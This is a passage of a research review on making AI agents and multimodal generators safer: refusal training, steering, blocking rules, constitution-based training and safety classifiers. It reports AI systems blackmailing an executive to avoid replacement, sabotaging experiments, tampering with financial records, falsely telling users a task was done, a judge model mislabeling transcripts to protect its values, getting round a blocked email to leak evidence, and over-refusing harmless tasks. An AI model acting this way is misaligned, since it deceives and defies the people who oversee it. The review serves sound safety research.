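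Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, tested a stronger prompt that told GPT-4o and GPT-5 they could write out a safety check before acting. They also gave the models a special tool for refusing. Refusals of harmful AgentHarm tasks rose from 0% to over 90% in both models, but refusals of matching harmless tasks also rose, from 0% to 19% for GPT-4o and 24% for GPT-5.

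The starting refusal rate of 0% is probably misleading. Without the new prompt, GPT-5 scored 0.11 out of 1 for carrying out harmful tasks, compared with 0.68 for harmless ones. It was probably declining or holding back in ways that the refusal measure missed, so the real gain is smaller than 90 points.

Steering along the refusal direction gives finer control but soon interferes with useful work. The table shows Gupta and colleagues' results for three models, each at two steering strengths. The output stayed coherent at every setting.

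| Model and strength | Unsafe calls on harmful requests | Tool use on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, none | 27% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B, weaker | 17% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B, stronger | 1% | 5% |
| Qwen3-14B, none | 54% | 66% |
| Qwen3-14B, weaker | 39% | 63% |
| Qwen3-14B, stronger | 24% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, none | 52% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, weaker | 36% | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, stronger | 2% | 12% |

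Weak steering had almost no side effects on Mistral and Qwen, but it left most of their unsafe calls in place. No setting removed nearly all unsafe calls without also removing most of the harmless ones or making the output incoherent.

### Refusal training without any tool calls

If tool calls and written replies used entirely separate mechanisms, training a model to refuse in text would not change which tools it calls. Nawal and colleagues tested this prediction in a small pilot. They fine-tuned seven open models on 80 harmful requests paired with short written refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with ordinary answers. None of the examples mentioned tools.

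They then gave each model one tool, which could only fetch a web page. Each of 296 new harmful requests came with the address of a relevant page. The harmless requests asked for a summary of the same pages, and before training, the models called the tool on at least 95% of these harmless requests.

| Model | Tool use on harmful requests, before | After | Tool use on harmless requests, after |
|---|---|---|---|
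| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 90% | 28% | 96% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 85% | 30% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 51% | 99% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64% | 28% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70% | 99% | 100% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 8% | 0% | 0% |

In the top three models, harmful tool use fell by 20 to 62 points with little loss of harmless use. Refusals can therefore carry over from text to tool calls, which counts against the idea that the two are separate. But with the same method, Llama-3.2-3B lost about a fifth of its harmless calls, and Granite and Mistral-7B stopped using the tool at all. Qwen2.5 got stuck repeating the markers for a tool call.

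Each model had only one training run, so a gentler recipe might have avoided these failures. The harmless requests were also easy to tell from the harmful ones. A better test of over-refusal would use requests that cover the same dangerous topics but have a protective purpose. Nawal and colleagues wrote such requests for another experiment but didn't use them here.

Fetching a page also isn't harmful in itself, and a model can give a harmful reply without using the tool. Before training, Mistral-7B called the tool on only 8% of harmful requests but gave harmful replies to 67%, mostly from its own knowledge. The pilot doesn't show whether text-only training would prevent calls that do damage directly, such as a payment or a deletion.

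Steering may help predict where such training will work. When Nawal and colleagues steered the top three models toward refusing in text, harmful tool use fell by 71, 33 and 6 points, in the same order as the gains from training. In Qwen2.5, harmful tool use rose by 12 points. This pattern could be a coincidence, since it covers only four models and the researchers chose the steering strength separately for each.

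### Training on whole runs with tools

Agarwal and colleagues trained models on the actions themselves. At each step, the model writes a plan and can add a safety check. It then calls a tool, gives a final answer or refuses using the special tool. The model generates four complete runs for each task, and a language model judge compares every pair and picks the safer and more appropriate run. A run's reward depends mainly on how many comparisons it wins, with a tie counting as half, much like the win rates in Pref-GRPO. The rest of the reward encourages the correct format and discourages long turns. GRPO then turns these rewards into advantages. The judge is given every tool call, so it can mark down a run that contains an unsafe action but ends with a polite refusal.

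The table shows refusals on AgentHarm before and after training, and completion of harmless tasks on a different benchmark, Agent Security Bench. $d'$ measures how well a model distinguishes harmful tasks from harmless ones, and is calculated from the refusal rates.

| Model | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | $d'$ | Harmless completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% | 1.8 → 2.2 | 90% → 84% |
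| Phi-4 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% | 1.7 → 2.1 | 78% → 91% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% | 2.2 → 2.0 | 44% → 85% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 98% → 98% | 34% → 39% | 2.5 → 2.3 | 84% → 79% |

Before training, Phi-4 refused far too often. Training made it more useful but somewhat less safe, and direct attempts to inject malicious instructions also succeeded more often (28%, up from 19%). Qwen2.5 got better at telling harmful tasks from harmless ones, while the two reasoning models mainly refused harmless tasks more often. For Qwen3-4B, the large rise in completed tasks probably matters more than the extra refusals.

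Most of these figures come from one training run per model. In six repeats with Qwen2.5, refusals of harmful tasks ranged from 75% to 94%, so the changes in $d'$ could be partly noise. The repeats completed 92% of harmless tasks on average, which suggests that the fall to 84% was due to chance. The explicit safety check does seem to matter, because a version of Qwen2.5 trained without it refused only 59% of harmful tasks, well below all six repeats.

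### Fixed rules that block calls

Developers can leave the model unchanged and have software between it and its tools check each call against fixed rules. A third of the runs in *Mind the GAP* used such software to block forbidden calls and remove recognizable personal data from what the tools returned. Under the neutral prompt, the software reduced the share of runs in which a model attempted a forbidden call and revealed personal data by 6 percentage points for Claude and 31 for GLM-4.7, with the other models in between.

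The models attempted forbidden calls about as often with the blocking rules as without them, although the test could have missed a drop of less than about 10 points. Blocking also didn't keep all the planted data out of the replies. The published averages imply that GLM-4.7 still revealed some in roughly a third of runs.

Little useful work seems to be lost, but the amount depends on how freely a model calls tools. On legitimate requests, Cartagena and Teixeira's rules flagged 1.8% of runs under the neutral prompt and 7.7% under the prompt that encouraged tool use. Some of the flagged calls were unnecessary anyway. In one run, DeepSeek requested the entire configuration, including secrets, after it had already found the single setting the user asked about. Gupta and colleagues' rules flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs with tools, depending on the model.

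Fixed rules have to be written separately for each set of tools, and they catch only what their writers foresaw. Both studies also used their rules to define which calls counted as unsafe, so neither could detect a harmful call that the rules missed. Because the rules check one call at a time, they can miss harm that comes from combining calls. For example, a model could fetch a patient list and a medication database in two permitted calls and then combine them.

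Cartagena and Teixeira also noticed that some models, after a call was blocked, tried other tools or told the user the task was done. They did not measure how often this happened. A developer who relies on blocking should therefore check what the agent does next and whether its report to the user is true.

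## Training on written principles when the model acts on its own

An agent can also do harm that nobody asked for. In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models as email assistants at fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model had instructions to serve American interests. The model then learned from the company's emails that an executive named Kyle was about to replace it with a model that had a different goal, and that Kyle was having an affair. Anthropic wrote the scenario so that blackmail seemed the only way to stop the replacement. For example, the emails implied that other employees had already tried and failed to change Kyle's mind.

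Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80%, GPT-4o in 15% and Llama 4 Maverick in none. The models behaved well when nothing threatened them and their goal didn't conflict with the company's. The researchers called the behavior agentic misalignment. Refusal training doesn't directly address it, because there is no harmful request to refuse. The model has to apply principles like those in a constitution to its own choices.

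### Why Claude resorted to blackmail

Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) argue that this gap was largely responsible for the blackmail. They think that in a situation its safety training hadn't covered, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about AIs that turn on people. They considered two other explanations: the safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behavior, or the behavior might have spread from other training, such as training on coding.

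Part of the evidence comes from a test in which the model could sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This would make sense if safety training had shaped how the model acts as Claude more than how it expects AIs in general to act. But misconduct was still common under the name Claude.

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change those general expectations. They trained a pretrained model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs, then gave it the same chat training as a control model. Misconduct fell, even though the stories weren't written to cover blackmail or the other tests. What a model learns about AIs before its chat training therefore affects how it acts as an agent. This doesn't prove that pretraining caused the original misconduct, because training can reduce misconduct without addressing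 its cause.

Misconduct fell during reinforcement learning, even in a model that had received none of the repairs. If the rewards had encouraged blackmail, it should have become more common. However, the training runs used only environments meant to teach harmlessness, so they didn't test whether training on coding or other skills caused the misconduct.

In Gemini, much of the problem seems to come from supervised fine-tuning. In Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, researchers fine-tuned copies of the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on the same 10,000 prompts, but with answers from different models. The tendency to blackmail appeared in copies trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro but not in copies trained on answers from open models. Pretraining alone can't explain the difference, because all the copies shared it.

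Roleplay had a particularly large effect. It appeared in the answers to 540 of the prompts, and using Gemini's answers for only those prompts was enough to produce blackmail. Replacing only those answers with ones from Olmo's training data removed the blackmail. Deleting those prompts had almost no effect, perhaps because the model picked up the same tendency from Gemini's other answers. A developer who finds bad examples in the training data may therefore need to replace them with good ones rather than just delete them.

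Anthropic and Google DeepMind agree that reinforcement learning was probably not the main source of their models' safety-related traits. In an earlier post, Google DeepMind traced most of these traits in Gemini to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning combined. The companies disagree about how much fine-tuning contributes, and its contribution may differ between Claude and Gemini.

### Good behavior with and without reasons

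Training on situations like those in the test reduced misconduct only modestly. Kutasov and colleagues generated about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and kept only those in which the AI behaved well. Training on these lowered Claude Sonnet 4's rate of misconduct from 22% to 15% on three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

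Changing how the AI explained itself gave much better results. The new transcripts were generated with extra instructions in the system prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and to leave final decisions to humans, and these instructions were removed before training. The AI resisted temptation in both the original and new transcripts, but in the new ones it spent more time on its ethical obligations and less on which option served its goal.

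| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No additional data | – | 22% |
| Situations like the test, good behavior | 30 million | 15% |
| Situations like the test, good behavior with ethical reasons | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

A low rate of misbehavior on a test is weaker evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere when its training data resembles the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios similar to the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios. Some of Sonnet 4.5's good behavior also seems to have depended on recognizing that it was being tested. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et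 al., 2026) cites an experiment in which suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%.

The last row of the table is the most useful result for someone moving alignment training from chat to agents. In the dataset for that row, the user has the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automatic defenses should be allowed to cut more of the network's capacity without human approval. The assistant declines to pick a threshold, explains why people should make that decision, and suggests ways to respond faster without giving up oversight. The assistant doesn't use tools or face a threat to its own existence.

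A model trained on 3 million tokens of such chats did as well on the three tests as one trained on 85 million tokens of situations resembling the tests. The chat-trained model also did best on an older version of Anthropic's broader alignment assessment. Good behavior learned in chat can therefore carry over to independent action, much as text-only refusal training carried over to tool calls in some open models.

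The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Claude drafted each answer in the dataset under instructions to follow the constitution, then rewrote it using the relevant section. Without the rewrite, misconduct was 19%, barely better than with no additional training, so training on chat about ethics is not enough by itself. Training on advice may also require better answers than training on situations resembling the test, which reduced misconduct to about 3% without a similar rewrite.

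### Documents and stories about the constitution

Developers can also teach a model the principles before it learns to chat. Kutasov and colleagues generated blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and other documents about Claude's constitution, along with stories about AIs that follow it. They took a pretrained model and trained it on these texts, then on ordinary chat data. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% with a large set of documents and an emphasis on positive stories.

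The 19% rate is still far above the 1% reached with advice, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The 19% covers only blackmail, in a model with little other safety training, while the 1% is an average over three tests of a finished chat model with additional training. The blackmail rate kept falling as the set of documents grew, up to about 350 million tokens.

Adding about 12,000 stories reduced misconduct by a factor of between 1.3 and 3 beyond what the other documents achieved. Many of the stories described how an AI handled criticism or set boundaries in ordinary but difficult conversations. The researchers don't know whether these psychological details matter, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would work.

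A model can know what a constitution says without following it. Models learned fewer facts about the constitution when the documents were converted into questions and answers, and models that knew more about it tended to blackmail less. But models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think. This gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, so the training had not fully connected the model's own answers to the character in the documents.

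The benefits lasted through further training. Kutasov and colleagues ran harmlessness training on four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which had first been trained on the documents. Those three outperformed the baseline throughout.

### Tools that the model never needs

The simplest fix modified the existing safety training. Kutasov and colleagues added tool definitions and longer, more varied system prompts to reinforcement learning tasks in which a user makes a harmful request in chat. They left the request unchanged, and the tools were never useful for answering it.

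Mixing these versions with the originals made misconduct on the agentic tests fall slightly but significantly faster. The model may have learned that its principles still apply when tools are available. But the researchers changed the tools and the system prompts together, so the prompts could account for some or all of the improvement. Testing each change separately would show how much it contributed, and either change would be easy to adopt.

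### OpenAI's result with documents about aligned AI

Two months before Anthropic published these results, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported that a similar approach made no clear difference to agents. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and later training. The documents OpenAI used came from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which had found that adding more text about well-behaved AIs to pretraining cut a 6.9-billion-parameter model's misalignment score from 45% to 9%.

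OpenAI's researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini. They trained one copy on 340 million tokens of documents about AIs that choose the right action, and another on the same amount about AIs that choose the wrong one. They trained a third copy on neither set. They then gave all three the same training in reasoning, mathematics and coding, with no safety training.

The effect depended on how closely the test resembled the documents:

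- On multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios, the copy trained on good examples did best and the copy trained on bad examples did worst.
- On most chat tests, these two copies did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the third.
- On agentic tests, which included secretly breaking rules and cheating on impossible coding tasks, there was no significant difference on average among the three copies.

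The chat results suggest that documents about AI ethics can help even when the AIs in them behave badly. OpenAI's researchers propose that such documents make misconduct more noticeable to the model, so it learns more from later training. This may also explain part of the effect of Anthropic's documents. Repeating Anthropic's experiment with stories about badly behaved AIs would show how much of the effect it explains.

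One of the chat tests was a version of Anthropic's blackmail scenario. On that test, the copy trained on good examples did better than the copy trained on bad ones, and both did at least as well as the third. The two companies' results therefore point in the same direction on the test they share.

### Combining documents with examples

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason why OpenAI's documents had so little effect on agents. They first trained models on documents discussing a model spec, which is a written description of how a model should behave, much like a constitution. They then trained the models on single-turn chats that followed the spec.

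In a small experiment, Li and colleagues trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on different documents, then on identical chats in which the assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. One copy's documents attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American things. The first copy went on to favor cheaper options in art and transportation, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. Examples of good behavior are usually consistent with several motives, and the documents can influence which one a model learns.

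Li and colleagues then tested models as email agents that discover they may be replaced. Training on both documents and chats cut misconduct from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Training on chats that included written reasoning, without the documents, left misconduct at 48% and 14%. With the documents alone, misconduct stayed much higher than with both. Qwen3-32B's misconduct fell close to zero without the documents when it was trained on 80,000 chats that included reasoning, so the main benefit of the documents may be that developers need fewer examples.

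The chats looked nothing like the test, but the spec was about self-preservation and an AI's attachment to its goals, which are the motives this test is designed to provoke, so a general constitution might help less.

The experiments at Anthropic and OpenAI differed from this one in several ways.

| | Kutasov and colleagues | OpenAI | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Discussions of a constitution, stories about AIs that follow it | Scenarios in which an AI chooses the right action | Discussions of a spec about self-preservation |
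| Later training | General chat data with a little safety data | Reasoning, mathematics and coding, no safety data | Chats that follow the spec |
| Agentic tests | Blackmail | Secret rule-breaking, cheating on coding tasks | Harmful acts to avoid replacement |
| Result | 65% → 19% | No significant difference | 68% → 5% and 54% → 7% |

The amount of text can't explain the difference, since OpenAI used about as much as Anthropic did in its largest sets, and far more than the 41 million tokens in Li and colleagues' scaling tests. A lack of reasons is also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's documents included the AI's reasons for rejecting the alternative.

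The later training is a more likely cause. If documents mainly affect what a model learns from examples of good behavior, they should do little when no such examples follow. The tests probably matter too, because OpenAI measured cheating among other things, and Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when training rewards it. To separate these causes, a developer could give OpenAI's three copies the same safety training and repeat all the tests.

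Li and colleagues also compared three versions of a spec with the same five rules. One had the rules alone, one added explanations, and one added more detailed rules. Both additions reduced misconduct, but explanations were better at preventing models from twisting a rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with the rules alone, 12% with more detailed rules and 2% with explanations. This supports Anthropic's choice to explain the principles in its 2026 constitution, although the result comes from one short spec and one kind of test.

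### Rewarding good behavior

OpenAI had more success when it rewarded good behavior directly. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations, each with written criteria describing traits such as honesty or caution. The resulting model beat one with the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 outside tests. These 44 included a test of deceptive tool use, although the new data didn't target tool use.

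In another run, all the new conversations were about health, but the model's score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks still rose from 0.14 to 0.40 out of 1. A run that used the first experiment's mixed-topic conversations but rewarded only general helpfulness produced no significant improvement on any of the ten tests compared. The gains therefore came from the reward criteria, since conversations about difficult situations weren't enough on their own.

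The method may work better on some models than others. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, but found much weaker effects on other models. They suspect that their data was not good enough for those models, or that the newer ones had less room to improve.

### Varied training and reward-seeking

Kutasov and colleagues recommend more varied safety training, but variety could also encourage reward-seeking, in which the model works out what its grader will reward and does that. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work in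 many environments, and reward-seeking is one of them.

Varied training can favor reward-seeking over habits that help in only one environment. In a simplified example, a model trains for 10,000 steps, divided equally among its environments. With 10 environments, a habit that helps in only one gets reinforced for 1,000 steps. With 1,000 environments, it gets reinforced for only 10 steps. Reward-seeking helps in every environment, so it gets reinforced for all 10,000 steps in both cases. In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can likewise come to dominate if the training is varied enough, even if it is rare at first.

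The experimental evidence is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that later versions of one model sided with their grader more than earlier versions did. But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) didn't find this effect in Olmo 3, an open model. Both experiments compared models before and after more reinforcement learning, so neither directly tested whether variety was responsible.

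Honesty also works in many environments, provided that training rewards it in all of them. But a reward-seeking model would look just as good as an honest one whenever the grader rewards honesty. The two would behave differently only when the grader makes mistakes, so developers who add variety to training should include tests in which the grader would reward the wrong action, such as impossible coding tasks. Jagadeesh and colleagues' results on these tasks are encouraging, because a model that had only learned to seek reward should have cheated more.

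### Failures after the repairs

Anthropic has used these methods since Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the original tests of agentic misalignment. Lynch and colleagues then looked for new failures in models from six companies. In one scenario, a model disagrees with an AI experiment it has been told to run. In another, a founder asks it to help hide a suspicious payment from investors. The table shows how many times each model misbehaved in 20 runs.

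| Model | Secretly sabotaged the experiment | Openly interfered without permission | Tampered with financial records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 | 20 |

The Claude models never secretly sabotaged the experiment, but they often interfered openly instead of just declining to help. These figures are rough, because a count of zero in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%. The researchers also developed each scenario by trying it on particular models, so a low count for another model may only mean that the scenario didn't suit that model.

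The most troubling result for constitutional methods is that a model judging another model's behavior can mislabel it when the correct label would be used to train against refusals. Lynch and colleagues collected 18 transcripts in which a Claude model refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as a request to help run a surveillance system. They asked other models to label whether it had followed the instruction, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". When the prompt said that "non-compliant" transcripts would serve as negative examples in training, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74% of the time. When the prompt said that "compliant" transcripts would serve as the negative examples, it gave the wrong label 3% of the time. In its written reasoning, it sometimes objected that the correct label would train future models not to refuse.

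A stricter definition of compliance reduced the errors. So did a third option that let the judge decline to give a label, but Opus 4.8 still gave the wrong label in 17% of cases. Constitutional training relies on a model to apply the principles to other models' answers, so a judge that changes its labels to protect its own values would pass those values on, even where the developer wanted to correct them.

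The failure could be a side effect of teaching models to reason about ethics, but the evidence doesn't show this. All the Claude judges came after the repairs, and the transcripts involved values that Claude models are especially likely to defend. GPT-5.5 mislabeled only 11% of the transcripts, but it might do worse on other subjects. Giving the same transcripts to Claude Sonnet 4 with and without the advice training would test the explanation more directly.

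In another scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 found that its fictional employer was about to publish a misleading safety result. Managers dismissed its concerns, and the company published the result. The model tried to email outside auditors, but software blocked the attempt. The model then gave the evidence to a hesitant junior employee and helped her write a message to researchers at other companies. Under its constitution, Claude should choose the most cautious option, such as raising concerns or declining to continue, when it disagrees with instructions. The model could justify each step by its concern for honesty, but together the steps went well beyond what the constitution allows.

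### Robots and image generators

These experiments all used language models that act by writing text, so they provide only indirect evidence about robots. If a language model plans a robot's actions, training on explained principles could improve the plans. But a separate network may turn the plans into movements, and better reasoning wouldn't stop that network from putting a hot pan within a child's reach. Developers would need to test the movements as well as the plans.

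The results are even less useful for image generators, which usually learn from images and captions and can't learn principles from an essay. A developer could instead have a vision-language model judge the images against written principles and use its judgments as rewards. That approach would depend on what the judge can detect, and existing reward models often miss even duplicated limbs.

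## Safety classifiers for images, audio, video and agent actions

Many image, video and audio generators can't decline a request in words because they produce only images, video or sound. Refusal training is therefore of limited use for these models, and developers rely mainly on filtering prompts and outputs, or on changing the model so that it no longer depicts certain things. Agents can decline in words but sometimes make the forbidden tool call anyway, so developers also put classifiers between agents and their tools.

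### Filters and concept removal in image generators

Developers of image generators can remove unsafe pictures from the training data, block or rewrite unsafe prompts, steer generation away from harmful content, or check each finished image before the user receives it. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), Google's report on an image classifier, describes all four methods. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that Stable Diffusion comes with a filter that looks for 20 sensitive concepts, such as "nude".

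*Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lei, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to remove a concept from the model itself. Some methods push each denoising step away from unsafe content, using the same guidance technique that makes an image follow its prompt. Others edit the text encoder or the attention layers that link words to parts of the image. SafetyDPO trains the model with Diffusion-DPO on a dataset built for removing harmful concepts. Image quality often suffers, especially when developers remove many concepts at once.

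Filters and concept removal usually apply one standard to everyone, which leads to over-refusal. A medical teacher needs accurate pictures of anatomy that a general filter might block as explicit, while a parent may want a much stricter filter than the default. Lei and colleagues trained a generator that also takes a user profile as input. For each sensitive concept, they generated one image from a harmful prompt and one from a safe rewrite. If the user's profile banned the concept, they treated the safe image as preferred. If the profile allowed it, they reversed the preference for the harmful prompt.

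They report better images for permissive profiles and stronger suppression for restrictive ones. But all 1,000 users were simulated. A language model generated their preferences from attributes such as age, religion and health, so the image generator may have learned stereotypes about what different groups tolerate.

### What the classifier judges

When a chat model accepts images, a classifier can check the user's request or the model's reply. Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, adapted Llama Guard to accept an image along with the text and found that replies are much easier to judge than requests.

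| Classifier | What it judges | Harmful items caught | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Request | 62.3% | 5.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Reply | 91.6% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4o | Request | 84.3% | 48.5% |
| GPT-4o | Reply | 78.8% | 24.3% |

Requests with images are often ambiguous. If a user asks "how do I buy this" about a photograph of several objects, the answer depends on which object the user means. The reply usually makes clear which one. GPT-4o's false alarm count is somewhat inflated because the model sometimes refused to classify an item, and Chi and colleagues counted each refusal as "unsafe".

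The simplest way to cover a new medium is to turn it into text and use an existing text classifier. A transcript keeps the words but loses the child's voice or the background sound that should have changed the answer in the speech tests described earlier. A caption includes only the details that the captioning model describes. In *Multi2AV-Safety* (Jiang, Miao and colleagues, 2026), guards that received only some of the inputs to audio-video generators caught 10% to 60% of harmful requests, while two existing guards that received all the inputs caught 61% and 72%.

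Checking a video one frame at a time loses information too. ShieldGemma 2 judges single images, so it can't detect harm that depends on the order of events or on the soundtrack. Its scope also excludes harm that comes from combining a picture with the words written on it.

For some content, developers match files instead of classifying them. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes comparing hashes (digital fingerprints) of uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material. This works only for images already in a database.

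### When the classifier runs

A classifier can stop a text reply partway through because the first half is already readable. A diffusion model refines the whole image at once, so halfway through, the classifier would see a noisy version of the whole image. A developer could have the sampler finish the image early and classify the result, as DenseGRPO does to score each step, but safety classifiers might misjudge images finished this way, as reward models seem to. Waiting for the final image gives the classifier better evidence but wastes the computation spent on every image the classifier blocks.

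Live speech leaves less time for checking, because the listener hears content before the classifier can flag it unless the system adds a delay. With agents, the check has to come before the action, because some deletions and payments can't be undone. A classifier that reviews the full record after a run has more evidence, but it can only detect harm that has already happened.

### What a category means in a picture

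Safety categories written for text mostly concern what the text helps or encourages someone to do. A picture can show violence without encouraging it, so developers also have to decide how much violence an image may show. ShieldGemma 2's violence policy covers only shocking or gratuitous images, such as those with excessive gore. Its developers relabeled part of the UnsafeBench dataset under their own policies. Few of the violent or dangerous images still counted as violations, so the developers mainly reported false alarms for those categories.

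LlavaGuard, an earlier image classifier, flagged 87% of the images that were acceptable under ShieldGemma 2's violence policy. With that policy in its prompt, it still flagged 60%. Different definitions explain part of the disagreement, but LlavaGuard also didn't fully apply the new definition. A developer who gives Llama Guard or a similar classifier a new list of categories should therefore test whether its verdicts change to match.

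Some categories need new rules. For example, Chi and colleagues extended the privacy category to cover attempts to identify a real person from a photograph, even if the model gets the name wrong.

People also disagree about which images are unsafe. The three annotators who labeled Qu and colleagues' images had an agreement score of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. No classifier can perfectly match labels from people who disagree this much.

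ShieldGemma 2's own benchmark has about 500 generated images per category. The table shows the share of unsafe images each classifier caught, followed by the share of safe images it flagged. The second figure is calculated from the published precision, recall and proportion of unsafe images.

| Classifier | Sexual | Dangerous | Violent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2 | 90% / 8% | 92% / 9% | 90% / 10% |
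| Gemma 3, not fine-tuned | 88% / 16% | 95% / 61% | 82% / 11% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98% / 29% | 99% / 37% | 100% / 70% |
| LlavaGuard, with the same policies | 99% / 31% | 90% / 39% | 100% / 71% |

GPT-4o mini caught every violent image, but it also flagged 70% of the nonviolent ones. An image service that used it as a filter would refuse most harmless pictures resembling those in the test. The benchmark favors ShieldGemma 2, whose training data came from a similar process. On the relabeled UnsafeBench images, ShieldGemma 2 still had far fewer false alarms for violence than GPT-4o mini (4% compared with 38%), but slightly more for dangerous content (11% compared with 8%).

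### Classifiers trained on photographs

Many image classifiers were trained on web pictures collected before image generators became common. Qu and colleagues tested whether such classifiers work on generated images, using about 10,000 pictures from LAION-5B, a web dataset, and Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated art. The table gives F1 scores for sexual images. F1 combines recall (the share of unsafe images a classifier catches) with precision (the share of its flags that are correct), and a perfect score is 1.

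| Classifier | Trained on | Web images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's filter | Not stated | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| NSFW_Detector | Web images | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | Web images | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| MultiHeaded | Generated images | 0.692 | 0.815 |

F1 also depends on how many images in each set are unsafe, so the size of these differences is uncertain. But the F1 of MultiHeaded, the only one of the four known to have been trained on generated images, changed in the opposite direction, which suggests that the training data matters.

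Classifiers trained on web images made more mistakes on pictures with an artistic style and on grids of several pictures. Both are more common among generated images, which may explain why the classifiers misjudged generated images. A small controlled test on altered versions of 17 images supported this explanation. Qu and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaVA on a mixture that included many generated images. On five other datasets, it did best of the classifiers they tested.

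False alarms varied widely too. For hateful images, the classifier Q16 missed 31% of the unsafe pictures and flagged 17% of the safe ones, while GPT-4V missed 14% and flagged 43%. Both classifiers are now old, but image generators keep changing, so a filter that works on pictures from one generator needs retesting on pictures from the next.

### Guards for several kinds of input

Newer guard models accept more kinds of input. According to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), Llama Guard 4 combines the earlier text and image versions, and SafeLLaVA builds an image classifier into the vision-language model itself. Other guards also check a model's written reasoning. The guard introduced in *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) had an average F1 of 93% on a test of such reasoning about images, compared with 89% for GPT-5 and 73% for Llama Guard 3 Vision, but the same researchers created both the guard and the test.

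*Omni-UBench* is the broadest comparison, covering 15 models and about 184,000 samples of text, images, audio and video. The table shows results for six of the models. The combined requests, which come from SIUO, are harmful only when the text and image are taken together. The look-alikes are harmless images with jailbreak-style wording.

| Model | Harmful combined requests caught | Harmful videos caught | Ordinary video questions flagged | Harmless look-alikes flagged |
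|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 71% | 31% | 14% | 37% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 58% | 65% | 2% | 25% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 37% | 13% | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, fine-tuned as a guard | 49% | 46% | 1% | 47% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 73% | 8% | 47% | 74% |
| OmniGuard-7B | 8% | 26% | 5% | 3% |

GuardReasoner and OmniGuard are both based on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, but they make opposite errors. GuardReasoner caught most combined requests but also flagged almost half of the ordinary questions about videos. OmniGuard rarely raised false alarms but missed 92% of the combined requests.

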